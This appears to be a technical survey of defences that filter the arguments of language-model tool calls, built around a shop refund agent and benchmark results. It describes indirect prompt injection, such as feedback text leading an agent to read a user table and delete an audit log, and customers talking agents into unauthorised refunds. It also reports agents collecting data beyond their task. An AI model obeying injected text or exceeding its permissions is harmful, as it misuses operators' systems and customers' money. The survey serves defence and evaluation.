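# Filtering the arguments of language-model tool calls: input screening, constrained decoding, allow-lists and execution limits

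## How a tool call is made and where it can be stopped

A tool call is a structured request in which a language model names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient, an amount, a file path or a database query. Software outside the model then executes the call, which may look up records, move money or send a message. Most arguments are harmless, but an operator who connects a model to real systems needs a way to stop calls with harmful ones before they take effect.

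A written policy states which tools and argument values the operator permits, and under what conditions. An argument is illicit, and should be stopped, if the policy does not permit its value for this user, task and moment, whether the value came from an attacker or from a mistake by the model.

Suppose an online shop has a support agent with three tools. `find_orders` queries the order database, `issue_refund` sends money back, and `send_email` writes to a recipient. The arguments of `issue_refund` are an order, an amount and a payment destination. Dana, a signed-in customer, wants a refund for order 1042, a broken kettle. Dana paid €60 for it by credit card.

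| Argument | Permitted value | Illicit value |
|---|---|---|
| `find_orders`: query | orders on Dana's account | all orders from Dana's street, whoever placed them |
| `issue_refund`: order | 1042, the kettle | 1043, another customer's order |
| `issue_refund`: amount | €60 | €600 |
| `issue_refund`: destination | the card that paid for the kettle | a new gift card sent to an outside email address |
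| `send_email`: recipient | the address on Dana's account | an address copied from a retrieved document |
| `send_email`: body | a confirmation of the refund | another customer's order history |

The permitted column holds only for now. Once the shop has refunded the kettle, the same €60 to the same card becomes illicit.

### From schema to side effect

The application first describes its tools to the model. Each description has a name, a plain-language explanation and a schema, which specifies the tool's arguments and their types in JSON Schema, a machine-readable format. The schema for `issue_refund` might specify two strings and a number. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's API inserts these definitions into the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the start of the conversation. The template in Anthropic's *Define tools* likewise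 combines them with the operator's own prompt.

Dana's message comes next, along with any text the application has retrieved, such as an order record or an attached returns form. The model reads all of this as a sequence of tokens, the word fragments it also writes in. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the problem to this step, because language models have no formal way to distinguish instructions from data.

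The model then generates its reply token by token, and a tool call is at this stage still just text. In the worked example in Hugging Face's *Tool use*, the model writes an opening tag, a JSON object and a closing tag. For the kettle, the object might be:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": "1042", "amount": 60.00, "destination": "card_on_order"}}
```

Ordinary software called a parser finds the object and splits it into a name and arguments. Whether the arguments fit the schema depends on the set-up. vLLM, an open-source program for running models, enforces the schema during generation if the developer names a particular tool or requires a call. If the model can choose whether to call a tool or answer in prose, vLLM does not enforce the schema, and the arguments may be malformed. OpenAI's strict mode enforces it in that case too. Even with enforcement, vLLM's *Tool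 Calling* promises only "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

So far, nothing outside the model has changed. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application takes the arguments, runs the operation under its own credentials and sends the output back to the model, which either writes another call or answers the customer. Dana's refund takes at least three rounds to find the order, refund it and send the confirmation. Each result is added to the text the model uses to write its next call, so a sentence in a delivery note returned by `find_orders` can influence the destination in `issue_refund`.

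Two variations affect what an application can filter or needs to filter. First, some tools run on the provider's side. Anthropic runs web searches and code on its own servers, and the application usually sees such a call only after it has finished. Second, developers can leave out an argument, and OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in values they already know. If Dana picked order 1042 from a menu, the application's code can supply the order number, so the refund tool needs no order argument and the model cannot get it wrong.

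### Where illicit arguments come from

A dishonest user can talk the agent into making a tool call that policy forbids. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in retail scenarios with simulated customers who try to do this. In one test, the customer wants a refund issued on a new gift card and sent to an outside email address, without the approval the shop requires. The customer cannot see the policy but keeps negotiating after a refusal. Tactics across the tests include urgency, claims of authority and stories that an earlier agent had already agreed. Averaged over six models, the failure rate with these customers was 17.53% higher than with four existing attack methods.

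*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack system that reads the company's policy, works out which false claim would unlock the request, and plans what to leave out. For example, a passenger with a non-refundable ticket might claim to have bought insurance and not mention the fare class. The attack worked in 70% of attempts against an airline agent running on GPT-4o, compared with 42.5% for a simulated user who asked for something forbidden without a strategy.

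Making the agent more stubborn does not solve the problem. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026), a test on shopping and Reddit administration tasks, found that agents dropped correct decisions after a deceptive appeal but held on to wrong ones when the user had real evidence. Often the agent conceded the point in the chat but never issued the refund.

Prompt injection is text in the model's input that steers it to act against the wishes of its user or operator. It is indirect when it arrives in a document, a message or a tool result. Indirect injection can come from what Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, call an external adversary, someone who cannot talk to the agent but can alter what it reads. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, give the example of an agent that summarises customer feedback. An instruction hidden in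 the feedback leads the agent to write a database query that reads the whole user table and then deletes the audit log.

Kim and colleagues also list a variant in which the attacker plants data but no instructions. A forged returns form with the attacker's account number in the box marked "refund to" would be an example. A screen that looks for suspicious commands would miss this form because it contains none.

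A model can get a tool call's arguments wrong without any attacker being involved. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) examined 36 failed runs of a retail support agent using GPT-4o and found that 55% of the failures came from wrong arguments or wrong information given to the customer. The agent usually chose the right type of call but filled in a value incorrectly. GPT-4o and its error rate are long out of date, but this kind of mistake, such as entering order 1043 when the customer meant 1042, is still worth keeping in mind.

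A well-formed schema does not catch any of these by itself. The gift card, the forged account number and order 1043 are all strings, which is the type the schema requires. (A developer can write permitted values into a schema, but the schema is then acting as an allow-list.) Checking credentials does not catch them either, because the shop's service account is allowed to issue refunds and the payment system receives a properly authenticated request from the shop.

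Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, argue that an agent's credentials determine what it can reach, which may be more than its assignment covers. They ran agents with working credentials against mock versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. In the main comparison, when only a prompt restricted the agents, 57.6% of trials ended with protected data in the agent's context or answer, or with a forbidden action completed. Their threat model treats attacks, model failures and "ordinary task pursuit" alike, since an agent may collect every record it can reach just because that seemed useful. A filter that checks an argument's value can likewise ignore which of these causes produced it.

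Some tools enforce part of the policy themselves. In τ-bench, the retail software returns an error if the agent names a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The airline's baggage allowances exist only in the policy text, and the booking tool accepts any number of bags the agent enters. Anyone assessing a real system has to check, for each rule, whether the tool enforces it.

### Four places for a filter

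**Input screening** checks what the model reads and which tools the application offers it, before the model generates anything. These checks can use Dana's message, the retrieved text, the tool list and the signed-in customer's identity, but not the call's arguments, which don't exist yet. No tool has run in the current round, though earlier rounds may already have moved money.

In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input checks run alongside the model by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that tools may already have run before a check fails, and a developer must turn on blocking mode to prevent this. The checks also cover only the initial user input, so they don't screen a poisoned delivery note returned by `find_orders`.

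The decoder is the part of the system that picks each next token. In constrained decoding, it first excludes every token that would break a given grammar or schema. It has access to only the part of the call generated so far, perhaps the tool name, the order and the first digits of the amount. By then the model has processed all its input, including any injected text, and the earlier tokens are fixed, but no tool has run. Only whoever runs the model has full control of this stage. Customers of a hosted model are limited to the schema and grammar features that the provider offers.

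Once a finished call has been parsed, a filter can check the tool's name and all its arguments together. It can also look up related information, such as who owns order 1042 and how much they paid. A rule check is a deterministic test applied at this stage. One common form is the allow-list, which permits listed values and refuses all others. A model-based check uses a trained classifier or a second language model to decide. The application can also hold the call until a person approves it.

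The model has finished writing the call, but the call has had no effect yet. Earlier calls have already taken effect, so if `find_orders` returned a stranger's address, the model has already read it. Yuan and colleagues observe that most current software executes the call with little or no checking first. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that developers "put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect", because checks on an agent's overall input or output do not run for every call.

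**Execution.** An execution limit is enforced where the call runs and restricts the number of calls, the rows returned or the effects allowed. A filter can check a call's actual effects only at this stage. For example, a query that looked narrow may match 40,000 rows, and a €60 refund may be the ninth that day. The application has already accepted the call, so the options for blocking or reversing it depend on the tool. A database can refuse a row or undo a change, but a sent email cannot be recalled. A filter can also remove rows from the result before it reaches the model, so that they cannot influence the model's next call.

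Product names do not match these stages. In NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, "execution rails" include checks on both a call's arguments and its results. OpenAI's "output guardrails" check the agent's final answer, after Dana's refund has gone out.

### What the measures count

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker's goal is achieved. For *n* runs of an attack with *c* successes it is *c*/*n*. An attacker who can open a new chat after each refusal cares about a different figure, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works, which Nakash and colleagues estimate as

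$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Their 70% success rate against the GPT-4o airline agent rises to 83.8% with three tries. An attacker can also revise the attack in response to how the defended system behaves, which is called an adaptive attack. A low success rate for a fixed set of attack texts is therefore weak evidence that the system would resist a persistent attacker.

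Task success is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes. Debenedetti and colleagues measure it both with and without an attack, and when there is an attack, they also require that it leave no side effects. Yao and colleagues also measure consistency, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, they estimate this chance as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ and average it over tasks. For example, if an agent completes three of four runs, its task success is 75%, but the estimated chance that two runs both succeed is 50%.

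A false block occurs when a filter stops a legitimate call. Yuan and colleagues counted 6 false blocks among 500 harmless calls, a rate of 1.2%. All six blocked calls were ordinary database queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembled a known attack pattern. At 10,000 legitimate calls a day, that rate would mean 120 interruptions. The agent could still complete some of the interrupted tasks if it found another permitted route.

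None of these figures is informative alone, because a filter that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A weak model can also look safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that, among 2024 models, the more capable ones tended to be easier to attack, probably because the others failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Definitions also differ between studies. Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent performs the unauthorised action, whereas the failure rate in TACT-Bench also includes runs in which the agent resisted the attack but then failed to complete the legitimate alternative, so it counts both harm and lost service.

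### AgentDojo and τ-bench

AgentDojo tests agents against indirect prompt injection by placing malicious text inside realistic tool results, such as the body of an email. The agents work on 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank). Each of the original 629 security cases pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number of combinations at over 900. Code checks the final state to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

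In 17% of AgentDojo's original test cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also sufficient for the attack. Removing the tools that the task doesn't need cannot prevent these attacks, so these cases are the most informative test of a filter on arguments. AgentDojo's users are honest, so it does not test the case of the customer with the gift card. *StepGuard* (2026) pairs AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer workflows. Some third-party instructions in AgentDyn are helpful, which makes it difficult for any filter that treats every embedded instruction as an attack.

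τ-bench tests customer service under written rules. The agent gets a policy and a set of tools, while a second language model plays the customer from a hidden script. At the end, software compares the database with the only outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that the replies contained the necessary information. The original has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, which *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) uses for evaluation, adds telecom.

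The benchmark's retail half closely resembles the kettle case and even includes a returns tool with an argument for the payment method, but a good score there is weak evidence that an agent obeys rules. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because common sense was enough for most tasks. An agent can also skip a confirmation that the policy requires and still reach the correct database state. *J-tau* (2026) reports that, even after revisions, the benchmark contains some tasks that are unsolvable or lack a single right answer.

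The simulated customers in τ-bench do not try to deceive the agent, so the benchmark is useful for measuring how much a filter disrupts ordinary service and how often an agent makes mistakes without being provoked. The relevant tests for dishonest customers are TACT-Bench and τ-break. Nakash and colleagues made τ-break from τ-bench by relabelling 20 airline cases and adding an authentication rule to 30 retail cases.

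## Deciding which argument values to permit

Every filter enforces a policy, which someone has to write precisely enough for software to apply. "Refund customers for faulty goods" is too vague because it leaves the order, amount and destination account unspecified. The policy writer has to set limits on each argument separately, which is much easier for some arguments than for others.

### Four kinds of bound

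Arguments with a finite set of permitted values, such as a recipient or a payment method, are the easiest to handle, and an allow-list suits them. In the kettle call, the destination was `card_on_order`, a label that the shop's own code maps to a card. If the tool accepts only two or three such labels, it will reject an attacker's account number.

A pattern or a range suits arguments with too many values to list. For example, a pattern can require an order number to have four digits, and a range can require a refund to be more than zero and at most €500. The lower limit matters because some payment systems might treat a negative refund as a charge. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, a language for access rules, that permits a refund only if the signed-in user is John and the amount is under $500. Such a rule stops a €600 refund, but it would let John refund €300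 for a €60 kettle.

The correct refund amount is what Dana paid minus anything the shop has already refunded, and the correct card is the one that paid for the order. To check either, the filter has to look up the order, and not every policy engine can. In AWS's gateway for agent tools, an ordinary Cedar rule has only the call's own input as context. It can require that the payment method be a credit card, but it cannot determine which card Dana used to buy the kettle.

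That leaves free text, such as the body of an email. Software can check its length or search it for card numbers, but deciding whether it reveals information about another customer takes judgement. The query in `find_orders` is nearly as hard to check, because many different queries can return the same rows.

When an argument is difficult to judge, it is often best to change the tool so that its arguments are easy to check. For example, `send_email` could fill in a template, and `find_orders` could take an order number.

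### Rules in Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give rules of this kind a compact form. Each rule names a tool, an effect (allow or forbid), conditions on the arguments and a fallback, which is the action to take instead of a blocked call. Conditions can compare values, test whether a value is in a list, match a text pattern, and combine these with "and", "or" and "not". In that style, the shop might write:

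```
forbid issue_refund when { 500 < amount },
  fallback request user inspection

allow issue_refund when {
  order match "^[0-9]{4}$" and 0 < amount
  and destination in ["card_on_order", "store_credit"] }
```

Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the model gets an error message with the reason and can try again with other arguments. Here a €600 refund goes to a person for inspection, who should be a member of staff and not Dana.

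A €300 refund on order 1043 still passes. Progent's conditions can compare arguments only with each other or with constants, so a rule can't check who owns an order. Instead, a language model writes new constants for each task. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. For Dana, it would replace the four-digit pattern with `order == "1042"`. After `find_orders` returns the price, the model can propose an update that fixes the amount at €60.

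The updating model reads tool results, which an attacker may have poisoned, so Progent compares each new policy with the old one. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and otherwise it is an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, tests this for every possible argument value. Narrowings take effect automatically and expansions need approval. A poisoned delivery note therefore cannot add a new destination unnoticed. It might still do damage through a narrowing: if the policy allowed any recipient, an update could leave the attacker's address as the only one.

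With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), another prompt injection test, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these runs to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore blocked nothing, and the protection came from the rules the model wrote. The first policy, with no updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

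Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within what the task needs. Shi and colleagues left out two such AgentDojo attacks, in which the injected text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

### Tying a value to its origin

Sometimes the author of a policy doesn't know the right value but does know where it should come from. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, build their policies on this, giving each argument one of three bindings:

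- A fixed value must match one stated in the user's request or in a trusted record that the application loaded beforehand.
- A derived value must appear in a named field of an earlier result from a named tool. If that tool has not run, ToolFence refuses the call.
- A free value is up to the model, which is acceptable only for arguments that carry no authority.

For the kettle, Dana's request would fix the order number, and the amount would come from the price field in the `find_orders` result. Each permission also has a call limit, normally one for an action such as a payment.

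ToolFence defends against what Li and colleagues call within-tool hijacking, in which the attacker changes an argument but not the agent's choice of tool. On ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, attacks succeeded 45.4% of the time without a defence and 5.1% with ToolFence. Removing only the binding checks raised the rate to 24.0%. The agent completed about as many tasks with the checks as without them.

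Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, use a looser test. The policy's author labels sources of text as trusted or untrusted and lists the sensitive arguments under `bound_params`. The user's instruction and selected fields that the application fills in are trusted, while free-form text from documents and tool results is untrusted. AgentCap rejects a value for a sensitive argument if the value came only from untrusted text. An account number that appears in both a forged form and a trusted field therefore passes.

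AgentCap's labels take less work than specifying a separate source for every argument, but mistakes in them can let attacks through. With GPT-4o, 5.09% of AgentDojo attacks still succeeded, down from 45.63%. Some of these exploited arguments that the policy had not bound, and others used a field that nobody had labelled. The rest succeeded if the agent merely wrote something, which no check on tool calls would prevent. The sample policy for `send_money` binds the recipient but not the amount, and a refund tool would need both bound.

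An argument value can come from a trusted source and still be the wrong one. Suppose Dana has two orders, paid for with different cards, and `find_orders` returns both. Both card numbers come from a trusted field, but only one belongs to the card that paid for the kettle. A rule can catch the wrong card if it compares several fields of the same earlier result. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to permit a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the past hour. A shop could extend the condition to require that one lookup result contain both the order number and the card.

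The larger problem for a shop is that ToolFence and AgentCap both treat the user's request as trusted. That is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose user is also its owner, but Dana is a customer and might be lying. If Dana writes "send it to this gift card", the card number comes from the request and so has an approved origin. In a test by Li and colleagues, five of 285 unauthorised calls got through for the same reason. All five came from one task, in which the request gave the attacker's account as the account of the user's new landlord. The shop should let a customer's request select an order, but take the amount and destination from its own records.

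### Who writes the policy

A developer can write the policy once for the whole application. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote policies this way for AgentDojo and froze them before testing. With GPT-4o and no attack, their agent completed 78.35% of tasks, compared with 68.04% under Progent's generated policies. They explain that the generated rules often allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted, and so blocked legitimate calls. The comparison somewhat favours the handwritten policies, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had read the descriptions of the test tasks. But a shop's developers would have a similar advantage, since they know what their customers ask for. If the rules already exist as a document, *NOMOS* (2026) can compile them into checks on tool calls.

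The data's owner may also want to limit argument values. In the system that Millstone and colleagues built, the agent's own policy can add restrictions to the data owner's policy but cannot loosen it. The shop's finance team could use this to cap refunds, even if the support team's developers wrote a policy that allowed larger ones.

Progent also has standing rules that take priority over the task's policy, but if a standing rule allows a call, Progent never consults that policy. As a standing rule, the four-digit allow rule for `issue_refund` would permit a refund for order 1043 even if the task's policy named only 1042. The allow rule therefore belongs in the task's policy, while the forbid rule is safe to keep as a standing rule.

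A general-purpose assistant gets requests that no developer foresaw, so a language model can write a policy for each task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes an early system of this kind, called Conseca. A model reads the request, the tool documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as file names and email addresses. The model then writes a constraint for each tool, with a reason that people can audit, and ordinary code enforces the constraints.

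In a trial of Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, the agent completed 14.0 on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. With a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, it completed 12.2 but also obeyed a planted email that asked it to forward security reports. A fixed policy that forbade all changes prevented the forwarding, but the agent completed none of the tasks. The trial was small and used a single planted email, but it shows why one fixed policy suits a general assistant poorly. A support agent does the same few jobs repeatedly, so its fixed policy can be much stricter.

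A model that writes policies must not read retrieved text. If it read the forged returns form, it might write a rule that permits the attacker's account number, and every later check would approve the refund because the refund complied with the rule. Conseca therefore keeps untrusted content away from the model that writes the policy. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) likewise has a model choose the policy once, from the user's instruction, and keeps it fixed whatever the tools return.

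This isolation can deprive the policy writer of information it needs. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The policy writer cannot determine which actions to permit without reading the email. ToolFence sends requests for missing permissions to a separate model for review. When Li and colleagues switched off this review in the ASB test, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defence. Derived bindings avoid some of these requests because a policy can refer to the price field of an order before anyone knows the price.

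*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft the policy before deployment instead of during each task. The model works from tool descriptions and records of harmless tasks and of successful attacks. The rules set out which tools each task may use, what no task may do, and when a call must meet a further requirement, such as a person's approval. An SMT solver checks each draft for situations in which the rules would break a stated security requirement. Administrators review the final version and freeze it.

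In their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, outcomes depend heavily on how well the policy matches the work. Task success here is measured without an attack.

| Defence | AgentDojo: task success | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDyn: task success | AgentDyn: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
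| ActGov, with the other benchmark's policy | 22.4% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Progent did well on AgentDojo but badly on AgentDyn, where the agent often can't identify the right target until it is partway through the task. ActGov held up better, but its model had learned from half of each benchmark's attack cases, and Progent had no such advantage. The last row shows the risk of reusing a policy. No attack succeeded, but the agent could hardly do anything.

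### Too wide and too narrow

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to define both errors, using a floor of requests that the policy must allow and a ceiling on what it may allow. A policy is too narrow if it blocks something in the floor and too wide if it permits something outside the ceiling. For Dana, the floor contains a €60 refund to the original card, and the ceiling excludes any refund above the price paid.

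A policy can look right and still be wrong. For example, suppose band members may download their own band's new album. A rule that checks whether the user has the role "band member" seems to implement this, but it lets members of any band download the album. When a model wrote 200 Cedar policies directly from requirements, 66% matched the intended policy exactly. With AutoCedar, 89% did. In AutoCedar, a person or a model first approves each requirement in small pieces, and a solver then checks the policy against those pieces.

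Even published examples contain mistakes. AWS's refund rule is supposed to permit "$500 or less", but its condition is `amount < 500`, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500. Tsai and Bagdasarian's sample policy requires the recipient to be a colleague, but its pattern accepts any address containing `@work.com`, including an attacker's `eve@work.com.example.net`. Testing values just inside and just outside each limit would easily reveal both mistakes.

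### A policy for order 1042

Dana writes, "Please refund order 1042, the kettle arrived broken." The policy below uses Progent's style with some additions. `session` holds the details of the signed-in customer, `db` looks up the shop's records, and `template` produces a standard email.

```
# Standing rule from the finance team
forbid issue_refund when { 500 < amount },
  fallback staff review

# Rules for this request
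allow find_orders when {
  query == "order_id = 1042 AND customer_id = :signed_in" }

allow issue_refund when {
  order == "1042"
  and db.customer(order) == session.customer
  and 0 < amount
  and amount == db.paid(order) - db.refunded(order)
  and destination == "card_on_order" }

allow send_email when {
  recipient == session.email
  and 0 < db.refunded("1042")
  and body == template("refund_confirmation", "1042") }

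# Anything else: block, explain why, offer staff review
```

The only value taken from Dana's message is the order number. The application can check that "1042" occurs in the message, or let Dana pick the order from a menu. Everything else is the same for every refund, so the shop doesn't need a language model to write its policies. A developer can write them once, with a blank for the order number.

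The model cannot search for the neighbours' orders, because the query has to match exactly and the database fills in `:signed_in` from Dana's login. It cannot refund order 1043, and if Dana had asked for 1043, the ownership check would have failed. A gift card or the account number on a forged returns form fails the destination test, whoever suggested it. After the refund, the amount still owed is zero, so a second refund cannot satisfy both conditions on the amount. (Two calls at the same instant might both pass before the database records either, which only a limit inside the payment system can prevent.)

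The policy also blocks some reasonable requests. Dana might want €10 back for a missing lid, or might have closed the card account since buying the kettle. Staff can handle these cases. If there are many, the shop should add a rule for partial refunds or store credit.

Two mistakes remain possible. If Dana owns both 1042 and 1024 and types the wrong one, every check passes, so the agent should name the item and ask for confirmation before issuing the refund. The shop could also refund a kettle that isn't broken, because it can't tell the kettle's condition from the arguments. It has to decide whether to take the customer's word, perhaps up to a certain price, or ask for a photograph.

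## Screening what the model reads and which tools it is offered

The policy for order 1042 stops a bad call after the model has written it. An operator can also get the model to write fewer bad calls by running a classifier over incoming text to catch injected instructions, or by offering the model only the tools that the current task needs. Limiting the tools helps even when an injection gets past the classifier.

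### How a detector scores text

An injection detector is usually a small language model trained on examples of injected instructions and harmless text. It scores each new text, and the application uses a threshold to decide whether to treat the text as an injection. In *RAISED* (2026), for example, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, an 86-million-parameter classifier, gives every new tool result a safety score, and a result that scores below 0.5 counts as an injection.

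The harmless examples used to train a detector matter as much as the attacks. A customer who writes "Please ignore my previous message, the order number is 1042" is using a phrase that is common in injections. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a detector can score well in tests on attacks and ordinary text yet block many harmless messages like this one. NotInject tests for this problem with harmless prompts that contain such trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.5%, and two other models flagged none.

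The detector has to run between the tools and the model to catch a poisoned delivery note. For Dana's refund, it should score the message, the text of any attachment and each tool result before the application adds them to the conversation. Kim and colleagues note that injected text can also arrive through the descriptions of third-party tools and the memory that some agents keep between sessions.

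### Detection rates and false alarms

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) is the most useful comparison for a support agent. Liu ran fifteen detectors on tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench. To get results that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed each benchmark's correct tool calls without a language model. For the τ-bench attacks, Liu added an instruction to product names, because sellers write these on a marketplace. A support agent would read the instruction during an ordinary product lookup.

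The table shows six of the fifteen detectors. The false-alarm columns give the share of harmless results that each detector flags at its default threshold. The detection columns give the share of injected results that each detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts. BIPIA is an older benchmark with attacks inside emails, tables and code.

| Detector | False alarms: AgentDojo | False alarms: τ-bench | Detection: AgentDojo | Detection: τ-bench | Detection: BIPIA |
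|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A team that chose a detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo. The gap is explained by PIGuard's training data, in which Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also contained most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Training on them did not help PIGuard, which caught 52.1% of the results with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those with a new one. Horizon-Labs's training data had no such overlap with any of the benchmarks, but it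 did include injections planted in documents and tool results. A shop should therefore look for a detector whose training texts resemble its own tool results.

A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose is also a poor guide to its rate on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flags 1.2% of business emails but two thirds of the tool results in τ-bench. PIGuard gave the confirmation "Password updated." the maximum suspicion score of 1.00. However, detectors with many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to have many on the other, so testing a detector on a few of the shop's tools should indicate how often it will raise false alarms on the rest.

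A general-purpose model can do the same job if the prompt includes the user's request and asks whether a tool result tries to make the assistant do something else. Two small models that Liu prompted this way caught between 54% and 78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), detection of indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93% across four differently worded prompts, with false alarms rising from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

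All these detection rates are for fixed attack texts, and Liu treats them as upper bounds because an adaptive attack aimed at a particular detector would lower them.

### What to do with flagged text

The application can stop the task, as AgentDojo's built-in classifier does according to *AgentArmor* (2025). For Dana, this would mean a transfer to a member of staff. It is the safest response, but every false alarm ends the whole task.

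In the *RAISED* set-up, the application instead replaces the entire result with a short notice, and the agent continues without it. This may also remove information the agent needed. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this set-up with Prompt Guard 2 and a GPT-4o agent. The agent completed 60.0% of tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, it completed only 20.8%, compared with 55.5% with no defence. The attack success rate fell from 37.8% to 27.2%. An attacker could disrupt such an agent just by triggering the detector.

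A more precise response is to delete the injected words and keep the rest. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to label each token of a tool result, then deletes any instruction addressed to an AI. This reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 34% to 3% without reducing task success. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an off-the-shelf model to copy out the injected passage, and ordinary code then deletes the matching words from the original. With GPT-4.1, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of harmless results, and none of the attacks in the test succeeded. With the older GPT-3.5, it flagged 11.2% of harmless results.

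A shop can get some of this precision by screening fields separately. If the detector flags the delivery note in a `find_orders` result, the application can drop the note and keep the price, which came from the shop's own records.

The application can also leave the text in place and mark it as suspicious, for the model and for later checks. This loses no information, but it relies on the model responding to the mark.

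Li and colleagues also found that some detectors could not distinguish malicious instructions from the helpful ones in AgentDyn, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The GPT-4o agent completed 53.3% of the harmless tasks when undefended, 10.0% with PIGuard, and none with ProtectAI's detector.

### Reminding the model of its task

*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes two defences that work through the prompt alone and need no detector. One repeats the user's original request after each tool result. The other, called spotlighting, puts delimiters around every tool result and tells the model not to follow instructions between the delimiters.

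*NOMOS* re-ran both on AgentDojo's banking tasks, along with the benchmark's tool filter, which removes tools before the agent starts. The agent was gemma-4-26B, a fairly small open-weight model.

| Defence | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Spotlighting | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
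| Tool filter | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |

Repeating the request has almost no downside. Without an attack, the agent succeeded in two more of 48 runs, which may be chance. But almost a third of attacks still succeed, because the agent can make any call that an injection leads it to make. The two prompt defences did even worse against AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks spread over many steps. In tests by Li and colleagues for ToolFence, 76.3% of AgentLAB attacks succeeded against an undefended Qwen3-max agent. Repeating the request lowered this by 4.2 percentage points and spotlighting by 1.9.

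Reminding the model of the customer's request also does not protect against a dishonest customer. If Dana asks for the refund on a gift card, the reminder repeats the request for a gift card.

Older results are mainly of historical interest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) re-scored published AgentDojo runs of a GPT-4o model from May 2024. Attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time with no defence, 40.2% with spotlighting, 25.4% when the user's request was repeated, 7.9% with a classifier and 6.5% with the tool filter. Without an attack, the classifier reduced task success from 67.1% to 42.1%, while the tool filter did not reduce it.

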